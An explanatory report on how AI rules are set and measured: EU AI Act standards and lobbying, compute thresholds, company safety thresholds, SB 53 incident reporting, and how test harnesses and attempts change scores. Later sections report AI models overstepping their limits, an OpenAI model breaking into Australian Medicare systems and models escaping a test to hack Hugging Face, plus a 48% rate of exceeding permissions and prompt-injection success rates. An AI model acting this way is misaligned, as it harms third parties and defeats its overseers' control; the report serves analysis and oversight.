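A company that follows a cited standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators must presume it complies with the part of the law that the standard covers. It can comply in some other way, but then it has to show that it does. Most makers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance, so their staff will probably use the standard as a checklist.

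According to DIN's *AI Risk Management*, the draft standard on risk management requires companies to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". A company's choice of limit can therefore decide whether its product passes. Suppose two hiring tools each wrongly reject qualified women 3 percentage points more often than qualified men. If one maker sets its limit at 5 points and the other at 1, the first tool passes and the second fails, though both makers have met the requirement to set criteria.

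One innocent explanation for the gap is that no single figure could suit both hiring software and the controls of a power station. The convenor of the working group responsible for the draft also comes from Small Business Standards, an EU-funded body that represents smaller firms, not from a technology giant. The Commission could still refuse to cite the standard, because its checklist calls for requirements that leave no room for arbitrary choices. But if the clause survives, companies will set their own thresholds, much as AI developers do in their safety frameworks.

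### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the committee's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, made its own by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21. It added people whom others had named in posts, and a few from sources such as conference profiles. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* reports the result:

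| Employer | People | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |
| Total | 143 | 100% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. The group acknowledges that the list is incomplete and that it couldn't confirm every member. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of experts at more than 200. If it was exactly 200, the list missed 57 people. The business share could then be from 39% (78 / 200), if none of the 57 worked for companies or consultancies, to 68% (135 / 200), if all of them did. Consultants also have a commercial reason to advertise their committee work on LinkedIn, which may have inflated their share of the list.

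The Commission agreed at the time that industry had a majority. A year later it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It based this claim on a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025. The Commission gave no response rate, and the results are on a platform that requires a login.

The two counts may differ mainly because of how they classify consultants. Without consultants, companies make up only 38% of the campaign group's list, and a consultant who works alone might well tick "independent" on a questionnaire. The group counts consultants with business because consultants don't have to reveal their clients. Some of its sources suggested that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office.

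Neither count shows that the largest technology companies dominate by numbers. Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google together had at least 11 current employees on the list (8%), slightly fewer than civil society had. The argument that these companies dominate depends on what they can do with those people.

### Votes, delegations and spare time

Only national delegations can vote in JTC 21, so the four organisations the EU pays to represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment cannot. A committee in each country decides its delegation's position, and business is strongly represented on the committees of the few countries that publish their members. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 members came from industry. In Britain, which still takes part, industry had more than half of the 89 seats and civil society had two.

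A company with offices in several countries can join several of these committees. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. One anonymous expert described seven people from different countries who voiced very similar opinions and had the same line manager. A delegation leader has to present the position that the national committee agreed on, so Microsoft could not cast three votes as it wished. But a leader has more chances than other members to influence that position.

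Having time for the work may matter even more. A member of one national committee said that about 20 people followed the work and at most five wrote the text. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), one of the four organisations without a vote, receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for all its standards work, not only AI. Large technology companies can afford to send several full-time specialists, who often arrive with an internal policy that can serve as a first draft.

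Most of this evidence comes from interviews with critics or people who asked not to be named. It is plausible and fits the published membership lists, but it doesn't show which sentences the companies got into the standards.

### The standard that companies failed to get

The clearest case concerns quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to keep its AI systems within the law. ISO and IEC already had an international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001. According to an expert who sat on both the international and the European committees, there was "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use it in Europe. Using the same standard would have saved work for the many companies that sell worldwide. A Microsoft employee who had edited the international text was also the editor for the European one.

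The problem was that the international standard defined risk as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act covers risks to people. Suppose fixing a hiring tool would save 200 qualified applicants a year from wrongful rejection but cost its maker €2 million. Under the international definition, the maker could weigh the applicants' rights against its own loss and decide not to fix the tool.

The Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the Act, and JTC 21 wrote a separate standard, EN 18286. JTC 21's experts went through the international text line by line, keeping what fitted and changing the rest. JTC 21 also declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the European consumer group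 ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and welcomes it as a stronger safeguard for consumers.

So the companies that wanted the international standard lost on the main point. They still had some influence, because the committee started from a text that a Microsoft employee had edited. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 closely resembled international ones. The argument also delayed the start of work on quality management by over a year.

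### The Ombudsman's decision

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that the Commission was letting private bodies work behind closed doors to write rules with legal force. The group wanted the Commission to publish the names of the experts' employers, make consultants name their clients, and release the minutes and working documents.

The Commission replied that it did not know who employed the experts, because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed them. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers and can advise but not vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found several problems, such as technical requirements at the wrong level of detail. The Commission also argued that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

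The complainant had suggested rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude everyone who works for an AI provider, and that much of the technical knowledge would be lost with them. That is a good reason not to ban these people, but it does not justify keeping their employers secret, because publishing an employer's name would not exclude the employee.

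Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration. She thought the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, was subjecting their work to meaningful review, and was trying to involve more civil society groups. But she encouraged it to press the bodies for more openness and made several non-binding suggestions.

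Her inquiry examined the Commission's conduct and did not determine whether companies had dominated the drafting. Outsiders still can't check this because there is no public list of employers.

### Late standards and a later law

The Commission first asked for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, with a deadline of April 2025. The committee missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In 2026 the EU postponed the rules that depended on the standards, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, explains:

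| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used in areas such as hiring and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 | 16 months |
| Built into regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 | 12 months |

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause. They had a fair argument, since it is hard to prepare for a rule when nobody has written the details. But if the law is delayed until the committee finishes, companies that can slow the committee down have a reason to do so. Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected that large companies had deliberately dragged out the work. There is no good evidence of this, and the committee also had to write standards for a law that was still changing.

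EN 18286 is the only requested standard the Commission has cited so far. It took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A company that follows it gets the presumption of conformity for its management procedures, but not for the safety or accuracy of any particular system. DIN's website lists 11 November as the closing date of the German public enquiry on the draft risk management standard. The standards on logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity are also unfinished, according to a list on Luxembourg's government site Portail Qualité.

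To speed up standardisation, JTC 21 has set strict time limits for dealing with comments, and the Commission has promised to assess drafts before they go to public enquiry, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The Commission's early check should catch clauses that depart from the Act. The time limits will probably be hardest on groups with only one or two people to read everything.

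The Commission could also write its own "common specifications" if the standards are late or inadequate. It told the Ombudsman it had no plans to do so for AI. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission proposed to set clearer deadlines for all European standards and to clarify when it can use this fallback. A credible fallback would make delay less attractive, because companies that held up a standard might get one they had not helped to write.

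### What changed in the Code of Practice

The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, identified partly by the computing power used to train them, to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the Code of Practice describes how. The experts who led its drafting included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part.

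Model providers also had workshops with these experts that other participants could not attend. *Bias baked in* predicted that the providers would do most of the work. In a second report, *Coded for privileged access* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl argued that the workshops gave the biggest developers a structural advantage. There was a practical reason to hold them, since these companies knew how the tests worked and would have to carry them out. But no outside expert was there to disagree if a company said a test was impossible.

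The successive drafts are better evidence of influence than the invitations, because they show what changed:

| | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risks that every developer must assess | Six, including large-scale discrimination | Four, without discrimination | The same four, and a search for others |
| Outside evaluators | Independent testing where appropriate | Required before release, with exceptions | Required before release, with exceptions |

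The four remaining risks are cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The third draft moved discrimination to a list of risks that developers could choose to consider. This suited the industry, which had been asking for a simpler code that did not go beyond the Act. There was also a legal argument for the change, because the Act defines systemic risks as those specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and a small, old model can also discriminate against job applicants.

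Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested, and the final text partly addressed their objections. It requires developers to look for further systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but gives them more freedom than the first draft did to decide whether discrimination by their model counts as a systemic risk.

The companies got less of what they wanted on outside evaluators. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, complained that the third draft still contained burdensome external risk assessments. The drafters kept the requirement, but a developer can skip it if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. A public call that stays open for 20 working days can count as such a search.

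Both exceptions are reasonable, since an outside evaluation of a minor update may reveal little and good evaluators are scarce. But a reluctant company could use them to avoid outside evaluation, because it makes the first judgement about whether its new model is as safe as the old one, and it could offer evaluators terms that few would accept. Still, a Code that the industry controlled would probably not have contained the requirement.

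### Who signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

Meta can legally refuse to sign because the Code is voluntary. It still has to obey the Act, which the Commission has been able to enforce against model developers since August 2026, but it must find its own way to show that it does. Signers don't get a presumption of conformity, which only a harmonised standard can provide. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested such a standard for general-purpose models. If the Commission does, the standards bodies will probably start from the Code, and developers will have another chance to argue over the list of risks and the outside evaluators.

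## Which models, risks and incidents get counted?

The strictest parts of the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply only to the most advanced AI models, so lawmakers had to define which models qualify. Both laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

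The EU presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). Its developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks. California's threshold is ten times as high, at 10^26.

### Just under the line

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for estimating the compute of a typical large language model:

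C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. The 6 is there because it takes about two operations per parameter to process a token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24

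This is 10% below the EU's threshold. But the formula covers only one training run, and the guidelines tell developers to include nearly all the computing that improves a model:

| What else the developer does | Operations it must add | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 9 × 10^24 |
| Spends 2 × 10^24 operations on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training reinforces what worked | 2 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
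| Has a model of the same size write 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, and trains on the best 1 trillion as well | 2.6 × 10^24 | 1.16 × 10^25 |
| Does the same, but publishes all the synthetic text | 6 × 10^23 | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| Merges in a second model that took 3 × 10^24 operations to train | 3 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 |

In the third row, generating the synthetic text takes 2 × 10^24 operations and training on the best of it takes another 6 × 10^23. The developer has to count the generation of all 10 trillion tokens, including the 9 trillion it discarded. If it could count only the tokens it kept, generation and training together would add 8 × 10^23 operations, and the developer would stay below the threshold.

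The exemption for published text is sensible because other developers may be unable to tell that text from the rest of the internet. A company could still use the exemption to stay below the threshold, but it would have to give the text to its rivals. The guidelines also exempt the compute used to train a "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one. The smaller model can then be much more capable than one would expect from its own compute total.

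A developer's estimate also only has to be accurate to within 30%, in its own "best judgement". The true figure behind an estimate of 9 × 10^24 could therefore be as high as 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. But the developer must document its assumptions, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less compute as a systemic risk if it is capable enough.

The Commission uses a lower threshold, 10^23, to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Its consultation draft had proposed 10^22 (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). The Commission explained the increase by saying that several of the smaller models it had used as examples came from academics and research non-profits, which the Act was not meant to cover. This explanation is reasonable but hard to check, because the guidelines do not name the models.

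### When another company modifies the model

A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, a third is 3 × 10^24 operations.

Suppose the original developer trains its model further, using 2 × 10^24 operations. The total rises to 1.1 × 10^25, and the developer has to assess systemic risks. If a different company does the same training, the resulting model is the same, but the company stays below the one-third threshold and normally takes on no duties. If that company uses 4 × 10^24 operations instead, it becomes the provider of a new model and would apparently have to count the original training too, for a total of 1.3 × 10^25.

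The Commission chose a relative limit because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. It expects few modifications to reach a third for now. But several companies could pass a model along, each adding a little less than a third. After three additions of 2.9 × 10^24, the example model would have had almost 1.8 × 10^25 operations of training, and none of the three companies would have crossed the line. (The guidelines are not binding and call for case-by-case assessment, so the Commission could object.)

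If the second company cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, its limit for an ordinary general-purpose model falls from 3 × 10^24 to a third of 10^23, which is 90 times stricter. A developer that keeps its compute figure secret can therefore leave its own customers with the stricter limit.

California's SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications". It has no one-third rule and does not mention synthetic data. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise every year on whether to update the definition, and must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model falls under it.

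All of these ways to stay under a threshold are possible, but there is no public evidence that a company has used them. The largest developers would gain little, because their best models are probably far above both thresholds. The incentive is stronger for a company whose next model will be close to a threshold.

### Models that stay inside the company

SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except when the access is mainly for "developing or evaluating" the model. Developers have to publish a report on a new model only when they deploy it, so they can use one internally for months without telling the public anything about it.

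California's government gets more information than the public does. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

A developer can become subject to the EU AI Act without releasing a model if it uses the model for internal work that is "essential for providing a product or service" or that affects people's rights. Screening job applicants in the EU would presumably count. However, the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A model that writes code for the developer's next product is harder to classify, because the developer could describe that work as either essential to a product or part of research and development.

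Keeping a model in-house is often the careful choice, because fewer people can misuse it. But the model can still cause harm without being misused. This happened in Australia in 2026 with an OpenAI model that the company never meant to release. Developers also have ordinary reasons to delay a release, such as unfinished testing, so a long delay would not show that a company was avoiding a report.

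### What the thresholds say

Once a model counts, the developer's own framework determines which dangers it has to test for. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the wording that three leading companies were using in July 2026:

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology (lower threshold) | Significant help to people with "basic technical backgrounds" | "Uplift" to "low to medium resourced actors", with extra expected harm "at severe scale" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors |
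| Cyberattacks | No threshold | "Sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" | Removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" |

The biology thresholds are similar, though none defines how much help counts as "significant", "sufficient" or "meaningful". The cyber thresholds differ more, because OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm would follow. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

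Uplift, the extra help a person gets from a model, also depends on what the model is compared with. For biology, OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind compares with a world "without generative AI". Anthropic names no baseline in its biology wording. SB 53 disregards information that people could find in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", by which the law means a large general-purpose AI model.

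Suppose 10 of 100 novices can plan an attack with a search engine, 30 with the best existing model and 35 with a new one. The new model's uplift is 25 percentage points against the search engine, but only 5 against the existing model. If every developer used the best existing model as the baseline, a series of models could each add 5 points and never cross a threshold of 10 points, even after most novices could plan the attack. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, prevents this.

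The "marginal risk" clauses at OpenAI and Anthropic bring back the moving baseline, because they let a company relax its safeguards if a rival has released an equally dangerous model without them. Google DeepMind makes the related point that its measures will protect society only if "all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". That is true, and a good argument for common rules. Stelling and colleagues say marginal risk clauses could weaken safeguards across the industry, but they don't claim this has happened.

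### A threshold that Anthropic does not read literally

Anthropic has a second, higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which covers significant help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" in causing damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anterola and colleagues show how the company's approach to it changed:

1. Earlier versions of the framework named the tests whose results would show that a model had crossed a threshold.
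2. The version of April 2026 names no tests. The company instead has to make "a compelling argument" that the model does not significantly raise the likelihood of catastrophic harm. It makes the judgement in each model's safety report.
3. In the report on Claude Opus 4.7, also from April 2026, Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the higher threshold. But it acknowledged that, if one takes the wording "at face value", "many models already" give significant help of this kind.

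Anthropic's stated reason was that a "very literal reading" does not match the risks the framework is meant to address, and it said it would probably revise the wording. The reason is plausible because a model that summarises published papers well could significantly help an expert team in some sense without making a catastrophe much more likely.

Dropping the named tests loosened the threshold, because outsiders can no longer check a result against a limit set in advance. The planned rewording could clarify the threshold. It would help if the new text described a result that would count as crossing it, and if Anthropic published the text before testing the next model.

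Of the cases here, this comes closest to gaming a definition, because Anthropic reported a better verdict than its own wording would give. But it told readers so, which a company trying to mislead them would be unlikely to do. It had also been cautious about the lower threshold, treating Claude Opus 4 as having crossed it in May 2025 without being sure. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.

Anthropic's cyber threshold went further and disappeared. An earlier version of the framework listed destructive cyberattacks as a danger but said the exact threshold was "not clear at present". The version of February 2026 dropped the category. Two months later, both Anthropic and OpenAI had models that could sometimes complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network from start to finish:

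| Model | Complete attacks | What the company's framework required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 2 out of 10 | Extra safeguards, because OpenAI rated the model "High" |
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 6 out of 10 | Nothing, because there was no cyber threshold |

Mythos Preview, the more capable attacker, triggered no commitment, though Anthropic voluntarily limited it to selected organisations. The timing looks convenient, but there was never a definite threshold to remove, and Anthropic kept testing for the danger. Gaming is possible here but has not been shown.

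### Can the thresholds share one scale?

Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds, which companies could make stricter but not weaker. For cyberattacks and biology they start from expected harm:

attacks per year × chance that each succeeds × harm per success

Suppose criminals launch a million attacks a year, 1% succeed and each success costs $10,000. The expected harm is $100 million. If AI raises the number of attacks to 1.5 million and the success rate to 2%, the harm is $300 million, so AI has added $200 million.

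Using their own estimates of the real figures, they calculate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview could add about $68 billion of harm a year. The figure is only an illustration, as they say, because many of the inputs are guesses and the calculation leaves out the help that defenders get from AI. When they assume that defenders prevent three-quarters of the added harm from simple attacks such as phishing, the total falls to about $31 billion.

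Simple attacks account for about 73% of the $68 billion in the calculation. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by the harm from "a single incident", with more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. A million separate small frauds would therefore not qualify, even if their combined damage exceeded $1 billion.

The proposed minimum threshold for cyberattacks doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A model would need stronger safeguards once it completed the full simulated attack at a measurable rate above zero, under a fixed computing budget. In practice, a single success would be enough to meet the statistical test, so a model is less likely to reach the threshold if testers run fewer attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing every attempt in a set of 10, but only an 8% chance in a set of 50. The proposal does require testers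 to fix the number of attempts in advance.

For biology, they found too little evidence to set a number. Most tests measure whether a model can help with planning and information, and no agreed AI tests cover the later stages of stabilising and spreading a biological agent.

For automated AI research, meaning AI that speeds up the development of more AI, they would track the rate of AI progress and check whether a new model breaks the trend. They think one such threshold can cover all three companies' wording. But somebody has to choose which years set the trend. Suppose an index of AI progress rose by 10 points a year until 2024, by 15 in 2025 with help from AI, and by 18 in 2026. The 2026 rise is 80% larger than the annual rise before 2025, but only 20% larger than the 2025 rise.

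### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, OpenAI asked an experimental model to find out how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the model had trouble finding the answer, then got into non-public parts of a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The model ran commands and retrieved internal files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen anyone's medical records.

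Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, based on documents tabled in parliament:

- 19 June: the model breaches the website.
- 12 August: by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, keeps for tips from the public.
- 11 September: the agency's staff see the email.

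OpenAI found the breach while reviewing its past training and testing. It had started that review because its models had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. That incident came to light in July.

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

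- Someone gains access to a model's weights (its trained parameters) without permission, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count in a test "designed to elicit this behavior".

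The Medicare breach doesn't seem to fit any of these. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The model got past the Australian agency's controls, but there is no public evidence that it deceived OpenAI. The exception for tests probably wouldn't have mattered, because OpenAI had given the model a research question and was not trying to provoke deception.

The Hugging Face case is less settled. KQED, a California broadcaster, reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. LawAI, which studies AI law, says it is far from clear whether the breach was reportable. It also notes that New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words as California. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

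Even if the Medicare breach had counted, the 15 days would have started only when OpenAI discovered it, which does little to make companies look for incidents. Counting from 12 August, the report would have been due by 27 August, 69 days after the breach and two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Australia. It would have gone to California, in confidence.

A broader definition would have its own difficulties. OpenAI's review identified activity affecting four Australian public bodies, and the number of incidents depends on the rule:

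| Public body | What the model did | Counts if harm is required | Counts if unauthorised access is enough | Counts if attempts are enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Services Australia | Broke into the Medicare statistics service | No | Yes | Yes |
| Victorian Department of Health | Used an access key that had been left exposed | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| New South Wales crime statistics bureau | Obtained system settings and logs through a public tool | No | Unclear | Unclear |
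| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Tried to bypass access controls and failed | No | No | Yes |
| Total | | 0 | 1 to 3 | 2 to 4 |

Requiring companies to report attempts would give regulators the earliest warning. It might also produce more reports than regulators could handle, since OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. A reasonable compromise would be to require reports only of successful break-ins into other people's systems.

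In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its response to it. Its notice had been slow and apparently wrong on one point. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the company's later account, as Gibson reports it, lists credentials among what the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between.

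Lawmakers wrote the definition, and OpenAI disclosed both breaches although SB 53 probably did not require it to, so none of this shows that OpenAI gamed the definition. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had opposed the law and now wanted a stronger one. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, calls its failure to cover the Hugging Face hack a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A company that kept a similar breach quiet could still be complying with the law, so nobody outside the companies knows how many there have been.

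## How much can the test procedure change the result?

Even when lawmakers and companies agree on which models to test and for which dangers, the tester still has to choose which version of the model to use, which tools it gets, how many attempts it has and who grades its answers. Each of these choices can be reasonable and still change the score substantially.

### One model, two scores

In November 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra received two scores, 100% and 70.3%, on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made of puzzle games that come without instructions. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports both scores and attributes the gap to the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can remember between moves.

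ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, has a standard harness that treats every company's model alike. With this harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The alternative, a "provider adapter", uses the memory features that the model's developer built for it. With OpenAI's adapter, the model's hidden reasoning stays available from move to move, and the software summarises the history when it becomes too long to fit.

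| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results* and is presumably an adapter score. The harness also changes which model ranks first. Anthropic's model leads by 11 points on the standard harness, but OpenAI's leads by 2 points with adapters.

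In July, OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which reports results for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

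OpenAI argued that testers should use the settings it uses in its own products. ARC Prize replied that standard settings keep the comparison fair, according to The Decoder. Each is right for a different purpose. Testers need the standard harness to compare how well models reason with the same help, and the adapter to measure what a customer can do with the product. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels, which seems the best solution.

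Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate a model's improvement. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9%. ARC Prize published both that score and the model's 62.7% on the standard harness on the same day, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the standard harness, so anyone who compares that with the 99.9% will think the new model is 92 points better. On the standard harness, it was 55 points better, which is still a large improvement. The other 37 points came from changing the harness.

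The harness affected the score more than the model's reasoning effort did. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for six levels of reasoning effort. On the standard harness they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and the model did better with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%). With the adapter, all six scores were between 96.7% and 99.9%. The published headline score is the highest of those six, and it came from the "high" setting rather than "max", which scored 98.6%.

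Even the human score depends on the scoring rule. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, while OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public ones. Both can be true because a game counts as solvable if people have solved it, whereas the 48% is an average over individual testers. The scoring also compares each player's number of moves with the median among those who finished the level. That median excludes people who gave up, so it is a fairly demanding baseline.

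### How hard the tester tries

Elicitation means trying to get a model's best possible performance on a test, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Developers have a strong incentive to do this on a benchmark like ARC-AGI-3. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on an earlier ARC-AGI test.

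In a test for dangerous capabilities, companies have the opposite incentive, because a low score may spare them from adding safeguards or delaying a release. Suppose a framework sets a capability threshold at 80% of a set of hacking tasks, and the harness matters as much as it did on ARC-AGI-3. A model could score 70% with a basic harness, which is below the threshold, but solve every task with the memory features that the company sells to its customers. The company could publish the 70% without falsifying anything.

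Weak elicitation has innocent causes too. Good elicitation takes skilled people and a lot of computing, and a developer can never prove that it has tried everything. Users often find better ways to work with a model months after its release. A score is therefore evidence that a model can do at least that much, and much weaker evidence that it can do no more. Readers can usefully check whether the company gave the model the same tools in its tests for dangerous capabilities as in the benchmarks it advertised.

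The result also depends on which version of the model is tested. In April 2025 Meta entered an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, in LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes. It came second. When LMArena added the version Meta had released to the public, it came 32nd. Meta had disclosed that the first version was experimental, so its entry was within the rules at the time. LMArena then tightened the rules.

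Safety testers also have to decide whether to leave the model's refusals on. Suppose a model could solve 70 out of 100 hacking tasks but refuses to attempt nine out of ten of them. If the refusals fall at random, it solves about 7. That 7% is a useful guide to what an ordinary customer will get from the model, but a very poor guide to what it can do for somebody who steals it or finds a way round the refusals. A developer who wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability should test it with refusals switched off.

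After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases "without production safeguards", and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. Customers used Sol with the safeguards, so their rate may have been well below 48%. In the comparison, OpenAI specifies that Sol was tested without safeguards but doesn't specify whether Astra was. The comparison is fair only if OpenAI tested both models the same way.

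### How many attempts?

A failure that is rare in one attempt can be likely over many. Suppose a model's safeguards fail in 1% of attempts to get dangerous help from it. The chance that they hold ten times in a row is 0.99^10 = 0.904, so an attacker who tries ten times has a 9.6% chance of at least one success. With 100 attempts:

1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63, or 63%

A company that reports "99% of attacks blocked" and a critic who reports "attackers get through most of the time" could be describing the same safeguards.

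The calculation assumes that each attempt has a 1% chance of success, whatever happened before. Real attempts are seldom independent in this way. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than 63%, and one who repeats a request that the model always refuses will do worse.

Anthropic's November 2025 safety report for Claude Opus 4.5 includes measurements that can be compared with the formula. The security company Gray Swan tested the model against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page.

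| Attempts | Attacks that succeeded at least once | Expected if attempts were independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The gap at 100 attempts probably means that some of the attacker's goals were nearly impossible to reach with this model while others were easy. But the verdict still depends on the number of attempts. A bank that would accept a 10% risk would approve the model based on the first row and reject it based on the second.

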